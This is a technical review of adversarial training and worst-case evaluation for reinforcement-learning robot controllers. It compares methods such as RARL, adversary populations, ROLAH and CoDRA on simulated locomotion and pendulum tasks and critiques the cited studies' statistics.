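Sun and colleagues summarize each policy by its average over five attacks, including random noise. By the inequality above, the lowest score is the better estimate of the worst case, and it can change the ranking. On Walker, SA-PPO has a slightly higher average than ATLA-PPO, 3259 to 3178, but a lower minimum, 1042 to 1224. (The gap between the minimums is well within the variation between episodes.)

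An adversary that applies forces chooses only a few numbers per step, so its learning problem is easier than SA-RL's on Ant. Its scores may therefore depend less on the learning method, but confirming this would require a similar comparison on pushed robots.

### New adversaries against policies trained with pushes

Wu and colleagues ended their UACER study with a test of this kind. The adversary could push the pole in Cartpole with a force of up to 0.005. Its limit on the legged robots was 1.0, and it pushed the feet of Walker, the foot and torso of Hopper, and the feet and torso of Cheetah. The table gives mean returns over five seeds, out of a possible 500.

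| Task | RARL | QARL | UACER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cartpole-Swingup Sparse | 107 ± 183 | 111 ± 189 | 335 ± 7 |
| Walker-Run | 258 ± 50 | 254 ± 47 | 342 ± 8 |
| Hopper-Hop | 14 ± 16 | 9 ± 8 | 97 ± 17 |
| Cheetah-Run | 268 ± 52 | 293 ± 42 | 313 ± 30 |

The paper labels the ± figures as standard errors, but they are almost certainly standard deviations, because five returns between 0 and 500 with a mean of 107 can't have a standard error of 183. If so, UACER is clearly ahead on Walker-Run and Hopper-Hop, but its lead over QARL on Cheetah-Run could be due to chance.

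The adversary explains less of the Cartpole result. The robot earns reward only after it swings the pole up, and the large deviations for RARL and QARL suggest that some of their seeds solved the task while others scored close to zero. Two other baselines scored exactly zero. One had earned almost nothing throughout training, so it scored zero because it failed to learn the task, not because the attack succeeded. Reporting each policy's return both without disturbances and under attack would distinguish failed training from a successful attack.

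The study doesn't report how long the final adversary trained or how many restarts it got. It also describes the procedure both as training a "dedicated adversary" and as continuing to train an existing one. If each test continued from the adversary used in that method's own training, the methods faced adversaries with different training histories. Wu and colleagues left plain SAC out of this test because it has no adversary, but an adversary that starts from random weights could have attacked SAC too. Without that comparison, the table can't show how much any of the methods gained from adversarial training.

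The earlier study by Dong and colleagues does include an ordinary baseline. Their method, ROLAH, keeps a herd of ten adversaries. In each iteration, it updates the three that do the most harm, then trains the protagonist to maximize its average return against the worst three. They prove that a herd of perfectly trained adversaries would be no stronger than a single perfect one, so any benefit of using a herd comes from a better search for strong adversaries, as with restarts.

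Each frozen policy faced a new adversary trained against it, which pushed at the same points as in the 2017 study. The table gives normalized returns for policies trained with TRPO. Each cell contains the return without disturbance, with random noise on the actions, and against the new adversary. "Population" is the method of Vinitsky and colleagues, which trains against all ten adversaries equally.

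| Robot | Ordinary TRPO | RARL | Population | ROLAH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 0.78 / 0.71 / 0.42 | 0.79 / 0.74 / 0.54 | 0.84 / 0.80 / 0.70 | 0.95 / 0.91 / 0.84 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.77 / 0.59 / 0.16 | 0.72 / 0.76 / 0.19 | 0.76 / 0.67 / 0.24 | 0.87 / 0.76 / 0.52 |
| Walker2d | 0.85 / 0.78 / 0.36 | 0.84 / 0.80 / 0.34 | 0.43 / 0.36 / 0.34 | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.68 |

Random noise is a much easier test than a trained adversary. On HalfCheetah, RARL's policies did slightly better with noise than without it, but the new adversary cut their return to 0.19. Although RARL's policies were trained against adversarial pushes, they did only about as well as ordinary TRPO's on HalfCheetah and Walker2d.

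This near-tie doesn't hold for every learning algorithm. When Dong and colleagues repeated the experiment with PPO, RARL scored 0.51 on Walker2d, compared with 0.30 for ordinary training. On Hopper, RARL scored 0.88, about the same as ROLAH's 0.87. ROLAH had the highest scores on the other two robots, though with deviations as large as 0.43.

The study's "worst adversary" scores are means over ten random seeds, so the strongest of the ten adversaries would have left lower returns than these averages.

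### Attacking a policy again after robust training

Lee and colleagues tested their own defence against new adversaries. They tried three ways of making their driving policies robust. Training the policy and the adversary together from scratch failed, and so did training a new policy against a finished adversary. The third method, continuing to train an already trained policy against a finished adversary, helped.

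At the shortest distance between the two goals, this cut the number of wrong goals per episode from 10.8 to 6.0 and raised the number of correct ones from 1.0 to 5.7. Without an attack, however, the robot reached fewer correct goals, 9.4 instead of 11.5.

The researchers then trained new adversaries against the five policies that had received extra training. Three remained robust, but the other two hadn't benefited from that training and were as easy to attack as before. The average of 6.0 wrong goals therefore combines results from both groups.

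The result for the three robust policies is encouraging, but Lee and colleagues had already found that their attack runs sometimes fail against vulnerable policies, and the paper doesn't mention restarts. Their adversary was also rewarded for reaching a particular place, so a policy that resists being led there might still lose much of its return to an adversary rewarded only for obstructing it.

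They found that the three policies had started to send motor commands at the limits of the allowed range much more often, which is a likely reason for their robustness. Across 20 policies for the Car robot, those that did this often were also harder to attack. The separate caps that Vinitsky and colleagues used rule out this way of cancelling a disturbance, so the defence may partly exploit how the simulator limits the combined command. The researchers also point out that constant switching between extremes wears out parts on a real machine.

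### Curves of return against attack strength

A test at a single force limit can miss a sudden drop in return just above that limit. A better test repeats the procedure at several limits and plots the return against the limit. The experimenter has to train new adversaries for each limit, since the best way to use a small force may differ from the best way to use a large one.

At a limit of zero, the curve gives the nominal return. The true worst-case curve can never rise as the limit increases, because an adversary with a limit of 3 can do anything that a limit of 2 allows. If the measured curve rises by more than noise can explain, the search at the higher limit has failed. The experimenter can then reuse the stronger adversary from the lower limit at the higher one.

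Curves for different policies often cross. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduces a training method called RADIAL and reports the following returns for HalfCheetah policies at four strengths of an observation attack.

| Training method | 0 | 0.0375 | 0.075 | 0.15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary PPO | 5566 | 5518 | 5179 | 1483 |
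| SA-PPO | 4175 | 4169 | 4179 | 4173 |
| RADIAL | 4724 | 4630 | 4480 | 4009 |

Ordinary PPO has the highest return at attack strengths up to 0.075 and by far the lowest at 0.15. An experimenter who tested only at 0.075 would conclude that robust training had made the policies worse, and one who tested only at 0.15 would not see that it lowers return under mild attacks.

The attack behind this table is fairly weak. At each step it looks for the false observation that changes the action most, without planning ahead. Sun and colleagues tested their own SA-PPO policies for HalfCheetah at a strength of 0.15. The return was 3624 under this kind of attack and 2512 under PA-AD. With a stronger attacker, the flat line for SA-PPO would probably slope downwards, and ordinary PPO would probably collapse at a lower strength.

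When the adversary is very strong, all policies may fail and look equally bad. In Behzadan and Hsu's pole-balancing task, where the highest possible return was 500, seven or eight interventions were enough to wipe out almost all of the return for any of the three policies, so a limit of ten didn't distinguish them. With a limit of five, the DQN policy lost 462.5, the PPO policy 268.2 and the A2C policy 224.

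In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) used such curves to examine how attack strength during training affects the finished policy. They continued training a HalfCheetah policy under observation attacks and then tested it at strengths from 0 to 0.2. Policies trained at one fixed strength did well near that strength, but the benefit didn't carry over to much weaker or much stronger attacks. Policies trained at randomly drawn strengths coped with a wider range.

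Their own method adapts the strength to the robot's situation. They give the example of a narrow bridge, where an attack that would be harmless elsewhere can make it impossible to cross. The method estimates how much return is still achievable from the current state without an attack, $Q_{\text{nominal}}$, and under the strongest allowed attack, $Q_{\text{worst}}$. It then looks for the strongest attack that leaves at least

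$$Q_{\text{worst}}+\alpha\,(Q_{\text{nominal}}-Q_{\text{worst}})$$

within reach. With values of 1000 and 200 and $\alpha=0.6$, the attack must leave 680 achievable. Training occasionally goes beyond this limit, so that the estimates cover the full range of strengths.

Values of $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 worked best. In the main comparison, this policy had higher returns than those trained at fixed or random strengths, both with and without an attack. Under other kinds of attack, policies trained for one strength sometimes did slightly better at that strength.

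These curves come from a less demanding test than they seem to, because Schott and colleagues trained no new adversary. Their attack works one step at a time, changing the observation in the direction that most reduces the estimated value of the policy's action. They tested one robot with three training seeds and left attacks on the robot's dynamics for future work. The results are good evidence that training at a single strength produces specialists, but each policy's worst-case curve could be considerably lower.

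### Scores that don't need an attacker

An attack can only give an upper limit on the worst-case return. A lower limit requires a proof that covers every allowed disturbance, and such proofs are partly available for small changes to observations. A program can take the range of possible values for each input to a neural network and calculate, layer by layer, a range certain to contain each output. If the lowest possible score of the policy's preferred action is above the highest possible score of every other action, no allowed attack can change the decision at that step.

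Oikarinen and colleagues use these ranges to score whole episodes. At every step, they list all actions that an attack might be able to cause. Absolute Worst-Case Reward is the lowest total reward over every possible sequence of these actions. It is a true lower limit on the return if the policy and the environment are deterministic, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with episode length. With two possible actions at each of 80 steps, there are about $10^{24}$ sequences.

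Greedy Worst-Case Reward follows only one sequence. At each step it takes the listed action that the policy rates lowest, so the computation grows in proportion to the episode's length. On short stretches of the video game Freeway, it gave the same result as the absolute version in every episode at three attack strengths and in 37 of 40 episodes at two others.

A policy's Greedy Worst-Case Reward can be very different from its score under an attack. In the game RoadRunner, an SA-DQN policy scored 44,300 under a standard gradient attack and a RADIAL policy scored 44,445, but their Greedy Worst-Case Rewards were 0 and 45,770. The gradient attack is designed to change the policy's action regardless of whether the new action is worse, so it can miss serious weaknesses.

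But a score of 0 doesn't prove that a real attack could reduce SA-DQN's return to 0. The calculated ranges are often wider than necessary, and the list may include actions that no allowed observation would cause. The greedy score can also be too high, because an action that looks harmless now may lead to low rewards later. It is therefore an estimate, whereas the absolute version is a guarantee.

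Such guarantees are rare for robots that walk or handle objects. Greedy Worst-Case Reward needs a finite list of actions, and motor torques are continuous. Oikarinen and colleagues used it only for games and tested their simulated robots with an attack. A push also changes the robot's actual state, so a proof has to cover the physics as well as the network. Small differences in state can grow from step to step until the calculated range includes almost every possible posture.

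Ground contact makes this much worse, because a foot that lands a moment earlier or later receives a different force, and the proof has to cover both possibilities. If it is uncertain at 50 steps whether a single foot touches the ground, there are up to $2^{50}$ contact sequences, or about $10^{15}$. Merging them into one wide range keeps the calculation manageable, but the resulting limit may be so low that a robot that falls over at once would still meet it. Engineers can calculate the effect of the worst disturbance exactly for a linear system, such as a spring with damping, but for a hopping robot controlled by a neural network they usually have to rely on the strongest adversary they can train.

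## Did training against a single adversary survive a stricter test?

In 2020, Vinitsky and colleagues re-examined whether training against one learned adversary prepares a policy for changed physics. They suspected that the policy mostly learns to counter that particular adversary. In their example, a robot that has learned to lean against a north or south wind may do badly when the wind stops or comes from the other side.

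Some invented returns show how this can happen:

| Gait | North wind | South wind | No wind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lean north | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Lean south | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Walk carefully | 7 | 7 | 8 |

If the adversary always blows from the north, the robot's best gait is to lean north. It scores 10 at the end of training, but 4 in still air and 0 in a south wind. The careful gait has the highest worst-case return, so it would be the exact solution of the adversarial game. Alternating training can miss it because the robot only practises against the current wind. Once the robot leans north, the adversary does best to switch to a south wind. The robot then learns to lean south, and the cycle can repeat.

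An unpredictable wind would fix this. If the wind comes from the north in a fraction $q$ of the episodes, leaning north earns $10q$ on average, leaning south earns $10(1-q)$ and careful walking earns 7, so careful walking is the best gait when $q$ is between 0.3 and 0.7.

A standard neural-network adversary can't easily produce a strong wind that blows from one unpredictable side for a whole episode. It draws its action from a bell curve at each time step. A narrow curve gives a predictable wind, and a wide one gives gusts that largely cancel out over the episode, so neither prepares the robot for a sustained wind from an unknown side.

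### Several adversaries, one per episode

The method that Vinitsky and colleagues propose, RAP (robustness via adversary populations), trains the policy against $n$ adversaries that start from different random weights. Before each episode, the program picks one of them at random, and that adversary acts until the episode ends. With $J(\theta,\phi_i)$ for the return of a policy with weights $\theta$ against adversary $i$, the objective is

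$$\max_\theta\;\min_{\phi_1,\ldots,\phi_n}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J(\theta,\phi_i).$$

This formula doesn't force the adversaries to differ, so the researchers rely on random starting weights and noise in the updates to make them differ. They expect that once the robot copes well with a north wind, some adversary will learn to use a south wind, which then does more damage.

With $n=1$, RAP is ordinary training against a single adversary, so the study could vary the number of adversaries and keep the rest of the method the same. Every run used the same amount of simulation, 700 iterations of 100,000 time steps. Each adversary learns only from its own episodes, so it gets about 33,000 steps per iteration with three adversaries and about 9,000 with eleven, the most that fitted in memory. On Hopper, performance on the final tests rose up to three adversaries and then generally declined. The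 researchers suspect that adversaries in large populations don't get enough training, but they didn't confirm it.

### Swapping adversaries between training runs

To check for overfitting, Vinitsky and colleagues trained policies with several seeds and then let each policy meet the adversaries from the other seeds. The results form a matrix,

$$M_{ij}=J(\pi_i,\nu_j),$$

where $\pi_i$ is the policy from seed $i$ and $\nu_j$ is the adversary from seed $j$. The diagonal contains each policy's return against its own training adversary, which is the number a researcher would normally see at the end of training. Each square averages 20 trials.

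Policies trained against one adversary scored high against that adversary and much lower against the others. All the adversaries acted through the same motors with the same limit, so the training was supposed to cover all of them, but each policy had learned to handle only one. This is the clearest result in the study, and it doesn't depend on any assumption about how pushes relate to mass or friction.

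Policies trained against three adversaries did well across the whole matrix, but two things weaken this evidence. Each adversary in a population had only a third of the training data, and Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that these adversaries may be weaker as a result. Each square also averages a policy's scores against the three adversaries from one seed, which can hide a low score against one of them. If a policy scores 3000 against two adversaries and 300 against the third, the square shows 2100.

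Testing all the policies against the same set of adversaries would remove the first problem. Dong and colleagues later did something similar for their own method, using the strongest adversary from each of two trained herds. One version of the method updated all ten adversaries in every iteration instead of only the worst three. It did badly against the strongest adversary in the herd it had trained with.

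A swapped adversary is also weaker than one trained from scratch against the frozen policy, because it learned to exploit a different policy. Vinitsky and colleagues didn't train new adversaries this way. They relied instead on their tests with changed friction, where the population also did better. Those tests support the claim that the population helped, but they don't show how the policies would fare against a strong adversary. The trained policies are public, and the researchers estimated that repeating the final training runs would cost about $100, so training new adversaries against those policies would be cheap.

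### Separate tests for tuning and scoring

Adversarial training makes it hard to choose settings such as the learning rate. Researchers normally keep the settings that give the highest return in training, but a high return against an adversary may just mean that the adversary is weak. A low return may mean that the policy is bad.

Vinitsky and colleagues therefore borrowed the three-way split that is standard in supervised learning:

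- **Training:** the nominal simulator with zero, one, three or five adversaries, or a simulator with randomized physics. All policies learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a successor to TRPO.
- **Validation:** a grid of torso masses and friction values, used to choose the settings. On Hopper both multipliers ran from 0.7 to 1.3. On HalfCheetah and Ant, mass ran from 0.5 to 1.5 and friction from 0.1 to 0.9.
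- **Test:** eight held-out tasks per robot, in which some body parts had the highest friction multiplier from the validation range and the rest had the lowest. In one Hopper task, for instance, the torso and leg had 1.3 while the floor, thigh and foot had 0.7.

After choosing the settings, they trained ten seeds per method, a stricter procedure than in most earlier or later studies. The weak point is how they chose the settings. On Hopper, they tried six combinations of learning rate and one other setting, running each combination once, always with the same seed. Hopper results vary a lot between seeds, so a lucky run may have decided some of the choices, and one method may have ended up with worse settings than another.

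The table gives the mean returns, with the change from plain PPO in brackets.

| Robot and test | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper, validation | 1182 | 1094 (−7.4%) | 2039 (+72.6%) | 2021 (+71%) | 2662 (+125%) |
| Hopper, held-out | 472 | 913 (+93.4%) | 1598 (+238%) | 1565 (+231%) | 1636 (+246%) |
| HalfCheetah, validation | 5659 | 5593 (−1.2%) | 5912 (+4.5%) | 6323 (+11.7%) | 3864 (−32%) |
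| HalfCheetah, held-out | 5592 | 5664 (+1.3%) | 6046 (+8.1%) | 6406 (+14.6%) | 3656 (−35%) |
| Ant, validation | 6336 | 6349 (+0.2%) | 6432 (+1.5%) | 6438 (+1.6%) | 6743 (+6.4%) |
| Ant, held-out | 2908 | 3206 (+10.2%) | 3272 (+12.5%) | 3203 (+10.2%) | 3613 (+24.3%) |

Training against a single adversary changed the validation score very little on any robot, and lowered it slightly on two. The study concluded from these scores that one adversary doesn't consistently improve robustness. On the held-out tasks, however, training against a single adversary beat plain PPO on all three robots and nearly doubled the return on Hopper. In an earlier workshop version, Vinitsky and colleagues printed only the held-out scores in the main table, so the table showed gains on all three robots even though the paper concluded that a single adversary doesn't reliably help.

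I think training against a single adversary was unreliable but not useless. Training against a population of adversaries was clearly better on Hopper and probably better on HalfCheetah. On Ant, using one, three or five adversaries made almost no difference.

The domain randomization policies trained on the same ranges as the validation grid, so they should have an advantage there. They had one on Hopper and Ant but did very badly on HalfCheetah, where they learned to run well at the lowest friction values and poorly at others. When the researchers moved the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, domain randomization became the most robust method on HalfCheetah too, so the two HalfCheetah rows reflect an unlucky choice of range.

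### Results on the individual tasks

The main table leaves out the spread of the held-out scores because the eight tasks differ so much in difficulty. An appendix gives the results for each task separately, and these change the interpretation of the main table.

On Hopper, the eight tasks fall into two groups with almost identical returns within each group. The table gives the average for each group.

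| Hopper tasks | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, D, F, G | 420 | 1166 | 2192 | 2148 | 1608 |
| C, E, H | 557 | 497 | 603 | 590 | 1683 |

All of the single adversary's gain comes from the first group, where it looks real. On task A, for example, the return rose from 410 ± 140 to 1170 ± 570, which is about four standard errors if the ± values are standard deviations over ten seeds. In the second group, the single adversary scored slightly below plain PPO, but the difference could be chance. Even the populations barely improved on PPO there, while domain randomization tripled PPO's return.

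The two groups probably arise because a hopping robot normally touches the floor only with its foot. MuJoCo uses the larger friction coefficient at a contact, so if the foot's default coefficient is about twice the floor's, the foot's multiplier determines the grip in every task. The task descriptions assign the high multiplier to the foot in C, E and G, which doesn't quite match the second group. But the match is exact if the labels G and H are exchanged, and someone probably did swap them, since the results table prints H before G.

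If this is right, the eight Hopper tasks amount to two conditions, a slippery foot and a grippy one. The validation grid already contained both, in the cells with normal mass and a friction multiplier of 0.7 or 1.3. Only the combinations of body parts were new. Five of the eight tasks repeat the condition in which adversarial training helps. Giving the two conditions equal weight reduces the single adversary's gain from 93% to 70% and the gain for three adversaries from 238% to 186%. Domain randomization then has a clear lead over both. Its lowest score on any task is 1560, compared with 600 for three adversaries.

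The small HalfCheetah gain comes from one task. On task A, PPO averaged 4400 ± 2160 and the single adversary averaged 5110 ± 730. Over the other seven tasks, the single adversary was 21 points behind PPO. But its standard deviation was lower than PPO's on all eight tasks, often by more than half. On task D it was 260, compared with 940 for PPO. This resembles the 2017 finding that adversarial training makes results more consistent. The populations had higher means on HalfCheetah, but their results also varied more than PPO's on most tasks.

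On Ant, by contrast, training against a single adversary scored higher than PPO in all eight tasks, by 140 to 380 points. In four of them, PPO scored above 5,200, and training against the adversary raised this by about 6%. In the other four, no method averaged more than 1,400, so the gains there are between policies that mostly fail.

None of the held-out tasks changes the robot's mass, adds an outside force, or takes friction beyond the range used for validation. They are a narrow sample of what could go wrong on a real robot. (The general problem of choosing settings on one set of tests and scoring on a similar one goes well beyond this study.)

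### Motor commands instead of forces

These results seem to contradict the 2017 sweeps by Pinto and colleagues. Vinitsky and colleagues conjecture that the results differ because the adversary in the 2017 work applied forces at hand-picked points, whereas their own acted through the motors.

That is plausible, since a push on Hopper's foot can imitate low friction more directly than a change in joint torque can. But the two studies also differ in other ways. The 2017 policies were trained with TRPO and the later ones with PPO. RARL trains the policy and its adversary in alternating blocks, while Vinitsky and colleagues updated the policy and its adversaries together after every batch. The force limits in the two studies can't be compared. Testing the conjecture would require training both kinds of adversary with the same learning algorithm and running the same sweeps on the resulting policies,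 which neither study did.

The 2020 results show that training against one adversary acting through the motors doesn't reliably protect a policy against changed friction and mass. They are not strictly a failed replication of RARL.

### Later experiments with one adversary and with several

A small, undated reproduction by Virji, Alhosh and Lo returned to an adversary that applies forces. They used Pinto's modified environments, with the original points of attack, and trained policies with PPO and with TD3. The adversarially trained policies matched or beat the baseline under changed mass and under hand-defined random pushes. On Hopper without any disturbance, adversarial training raised the return from 705 to 1879 with PPO and from 3262 to 3436 with TD3.

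This fits the conjecture about forces only loosely. The PPO baseline for HalfCheetah scored 668 on a task where the best policies from 2017 passed 5,000, so it had hardly learned to run. Virji and colleagues blame insufficient tuning for the cases where the adversary didn't help, but poor tuning could just as well have held back the baselines in the cases where the adversary did help. They also didn't train new adversaries against the finished policies.

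Dong and colleagues provide better evidence. They applied forces at the same points as in 2017 and used new adversaries. RARL and ordinary TRPO nearly tied on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, which suggests that applying forces at well-chosen points isn't enough to make single-adversary training work.

In a repeat of the experiment with PPO, the algorithm that Vinitsky and colleagues had used, the population lost its advantage. Against new adversaries on Hopper, the normalized return was 0.65 for ordinary training, 0.88 for one adversary and 0.68 for a population. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the returns for one adversary and a population were within 0.04 of each other. A population of three might have done better than the ten used here, since Vinitsky and colleagues had found that more than about three didn't help on Hopper. Even so, the order of the methods evidently depends on the learning algorithm,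 so results from three robots and one algorithm don't establish that several adversaries generally beat one.

Curi, Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also froze policies from both methods, then trained a new adversary against each for 200 episodes. The population method had learned to stabilize a pendulum against its training adversaries, but it failed against the new one. The swap test couldn't rule out this outcome. However, these policies had trained for only 1,000 episodes, while the 2020 policies had trained for at least 70,000, given the limit of 1,000 steps per episode. Curi and colleagues attribute the poor scores of RARL and RAP to their need for more data.

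Results from two-player games suggest that training against a population of opponents makes a policy harder to exploit but does not make it safe. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, a 2022 study, reports that earlier defences protected a policy against one adversary but not against new ones. In its experiments, new adversaries could still learn to beat policies trained against larger populations, but they needed more training. On this evidence, a robustness score for a population-trained policy means little unless the experimenter also reports how long the attacker trained.

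Stanton, Fakoor and colleagues, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment*, used a population of two, mainly to stop the policy and its adversary from cycling through the same strategies. Their adversary slightly shifts the state that the learning algorithm uses to estimate future returns. At test time, they scaled the friction or the mass of the whole robot. Over ten seeds, the policies worked across a wider range of friction and mass than policies trained with SAC alone on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, but there was little or no benefit on HalfCheetah and Humanoid.

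Stanton and colleagues included a control that the 2017 and 2020 studies lack. They replaced the learned adversary with random noise, tuned the noise separately, and found that the learned adversary gave more consistent gains. So at least in this setting, it matters that the disturbance is adversarial. They didn't train with just one adversary, so the experiment can't show whether the second adversary contributed anything.

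Wu and colleagues, whose 2026 method still uses one adversary, offer another explanation for why single-adversary training fails. They argue that the adversary often pushes the robot into positions from which no policy could recover, so the robot learns little from those episodes. Their method gives the adversary a lower reward when the robot is already close to falling. On Walker-Run, this produced higher returns and less variation over five seeds than training with an unrestricted adversary, while attacking harder when the robot was close to falling made training worse. An adversary can be both too predictable and too destructive, and adding more adversaries addresses only the predictability.

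Vinitsky and colleagues left open whether a population would still be needed if a single adversary could randomize, for instance by using a random number to choose which way to blow. Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2025) take a related approach in *Variational Adversarial Training Towards Policies with Improved Robustness*. They optimize a probability distribution over adversaries and train the policy to raise the lower end of its returns under the worst such distribution. They report better robustness than earlier methods, which supports the reasoning behind the wind example. However, they also changed the policy's own objective, which may account for part of the gain.

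## Does training against one kind of disturbance protect against another?

Training against one kind of disturbance has protected policies against another in some of the pairings researchers have tried, but has made policies worse in others. In one pairing, Vinitsky and colleagues trained policies against disturbed motor commands and tested them on changed friction. Someone who can't predict what will go wrong with a robot needs to know about many pairings, such as a policy trained against pushes that then faces a late motor command.

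### A matrix of training and test disturbances

An experimenter can arrange such tests in a matrix, with a row for each kind of training disturbance and a column for each kind of test. Let $M_{ij}$ be the average return of policies trained against kind $i$ and tested with kind $j$. Row 0 is ordinary training. The gain from robust training is then

$$G_{ij}=M_{ij}-M_{0j},$$

or the reverse difference if a study reports costs. The returns in this example are invented.

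| Trained with | No disturbance | Pushes | Heavier torso | Delayed commands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 3000 | 1500 | 1500 | 1500 |
| Pushes | 2900 | 2700 | 1900 | 1100 |
| Varied mass | 2900 | 1600 | 2700 | 1500 |
| Varied delay | 2800 | 1400 | 1600 | 2600 |

On the diagonal, where training and test use the same kind of disturbance, the gains are 1200, 1200 and 1100. The six other gains range from −400 to 400 and average 17. Averaging all nine would give 400, which looks like a general improvement even though training barely helped, on average, against other kinds of disturbance. The diagonal should therefore be averaged separately from the other six gains.

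The diagonal is still useful for checking that the training worked. If push-trained policies withstand pushes no better than ordinary ones, they gained no protection that could transfer, so a poor score with a heavier torso is weak evidence about whether protection transfers.

Scores should be compared down a column, because a lower score elsewhere in the same row may only mean that the test is harder. In the example, the experimenter set the strength of each test so that ordinary policies lose half their return, which makes the columns roughly comparable. None of the studies below set test strength this way.

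The column of results without a disturbance matters too, because part of one policy's lead over another when the torso is heavier may already exist in the unmodified environment, as it probably did on Hopper in 2017.

### When to expect transfer

Transfer is most plausible when the new change acts on the body much as the training force did, since an error in mass is equivalent to an extra force. Delay and sensor error work differently. A minimal model of a balancing controller shows how training against pushes could even make them more harmful. Let $x$ be the robot's distance from its target position. The controller moves the robot back at a speed of $k$ times the distance it measured $\tau$ seconds ago, while a steady disturbance $F$ moves it away:

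$$\dot x(t)=-k\,x(t-\tau)+F.$$

The robot settles only if $k\tau<\pi/2$, in which case it comes to rest at $x=F/k$. A larger $k$ therefore reduces the displacement but also the delay the controller can tolerate. With $k=5$ per second, a disturbance of 1 moves the robot by 0.2, and the controller tolerates delays of up to 0.31 seconds. With $k=10$, the displacement drops to 0.1 and the tolerable delay to 0.16 seconds. Training against pushes favours $k=10$, even though that controller tolerates less delay.

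Sensor errors have a similar effect. If the sensor reads too high by a constant $b$, the robot settles at $F/k-b$, and no value of $k$ removes the second term. Rapid random noise in the sensor shakes the robot more as $k$ grows. A neural network can learn a more complex response than a single $k$, such as reacting strongly only to large deviations, so the model shows a risk but doesn't predict what every push-trained policy will do.

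A changed body shape falls in between. A jammed joint is equivalent to an extra torque large enough to hold the joint still, and that torque may be far above the training limit. The robot may also need a different gait.

### Pushes and masses on a single pendulum

Lee and Lee filled in several rows of such a matrix for two pole-balancing tasks. They were testing their own method, CoDRA (cost-to-disturbance ratio adversarial training), which changes the adversary's goal. RARL's adversary raises the total cost. CoDRA's adversary raises the ratio

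$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \gamma^k c_{k+1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \gamma^k \lVert w_k\rVert^2\right]},$$

where $c_{k+1}$ is the cost that follows step $k$, $w_k$ is the push, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. Doubling every push multiplies the denominator by four, so it pays only if the cost more than quadruples. This weakens the incentive to push as hard as possible all the time. The controller's goal is still to lower the cost. The ratio resembles a measure from control theory that comes with worst-case guarantees, but Lee and Lee state that CoDRA has no such guarantee.

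The experiment compared CoDRA with plain DDPG, DDPG trained with randomized masses, DDPG trained with random pushes, RARL, and the two methods of Tessler and colleagues, in which an adversary blends its action with the controller's or sometimes replaces it. Each method had 20 seeds and 100,000 training steps.

At test time, Lee and Lee removed every learned adversary. In one test, they kept the masses normal and applied a constant sideways force of up to 6 to the pole. The training adversaries were limited to 2.5 on this task, so the two largest test forces, 4 and 6, exceeded that limit. In the other test, they applied no force and multiplied the pole's mass by 0.25 to 4 and the cart's by 0.5 to 2. The mass-randomized policies had trained on ranges that included all 15 mass combinations tested. The table gives average costs, so lower is better.

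| Training | No disturbance | Force of 6 | Worst mass cell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain DDPG | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Randomized masses | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| RARL | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| Adversary replaces actions | 4.24 | 43.33 | 20.28 |
| Adversary blends actions | 8.17 | 34.66 | 28.73 |
| Random pushes | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
| CoDRA | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |

For scale, a pole that lay flat for the whole episode would cost about 156.

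Training with randomized masses gave the lowest cost in the worst mass cell, 7.6 below plain DDPG, but the highest cost under the largest force, 24.8 above plain DDPG. It had made the policies much worse at withstanding a steady push.

RARL's result is less informative than it looks, because its policies performed practically the same as plain DDPG's under the force and so had gained no protection that could carry over to other masses. One likely reason for the lack of protection is that the test force was more than twice the training limit. Another is that RARL's controller and adversary took turns learning in blocks of ten episodes, so the controller learned for only about half of the training steps.

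Costs varied widely between seeds. Under the force of 6, the standard deviation was 22.8 for CoDRA and 19.0 for RARL. Lee and Lee's significance tests compare CoDRA with each baseline, and on this task CoDRA didn't differ clearly from the best baseline in any test. It came closest to a clear difference in the average over the mass grid, where its cost was 6.77 and the randomized-mass baseline's was 3.17 ($t=2.0$).

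They didn't test the baselines against each other. Under the force, the mass-randomized policies trailed RARL by 25, which is nearly four standard errors if they varied about as much as CoDRA's and RARL's policies. In the worst mass cell they led RARL by 10, which is less than two standard errors by a similar estimate. So the evidence that mass randomization hurt performance under a steady push is stronger than the evidence that it helped when the mass changed, at least in the worst cell.

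The worst combination of pole and cart mass also differs between methods. CoDRA did worst with the lightest pole and the heaviest cart, where plain DDPG had a cost of 10.44, the lowest of any baseline. Plain DDPG's highest cost, 19.40, came at a different combination. Mass randomization lowered the highest cost but was not best at every mass.

### Pushes and masses on a double pendulum

The second task adds another link on top of the first. If the tip drops too low, the episode ends with a penalty of 10. In training, the adversaries pushed the upper link, and only the largest test force exceeded the adversaries' force limit. For the mass test, Lee and Lee multiplied each link's mass by 0.5, 1 or 2, which gives nine combinations.

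CoDRA did far better here. At a force of 4, its cost was 2.63, compared with 5.13 for RARL, the best baseline. CoDRA's pendulum fell in 8% of episodes, while those of the five main baselines fell in 54–100%. Up to this force, CoDRA led every baseline by at least 3.7 standard errors. At a force of 6, almost everything failed, and even CoDRA's pendulum fell in 78% of episodes. Its cost was 7.29, compared with 8.01 for RARL. That lead is 2.1 standard errors, which is weak evidence because the study makes many comparisons without correcting for their number.

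CoDRA had never trained with varied masses, but its cost stayed below 0.7 in eight of the nine mass combinations. In those eight, the best of the five main baselines had costs 2 to 14 times as high. In the ninth, which paired a heavy upper link with a light lower one, CoDRA's cost was 6.17.

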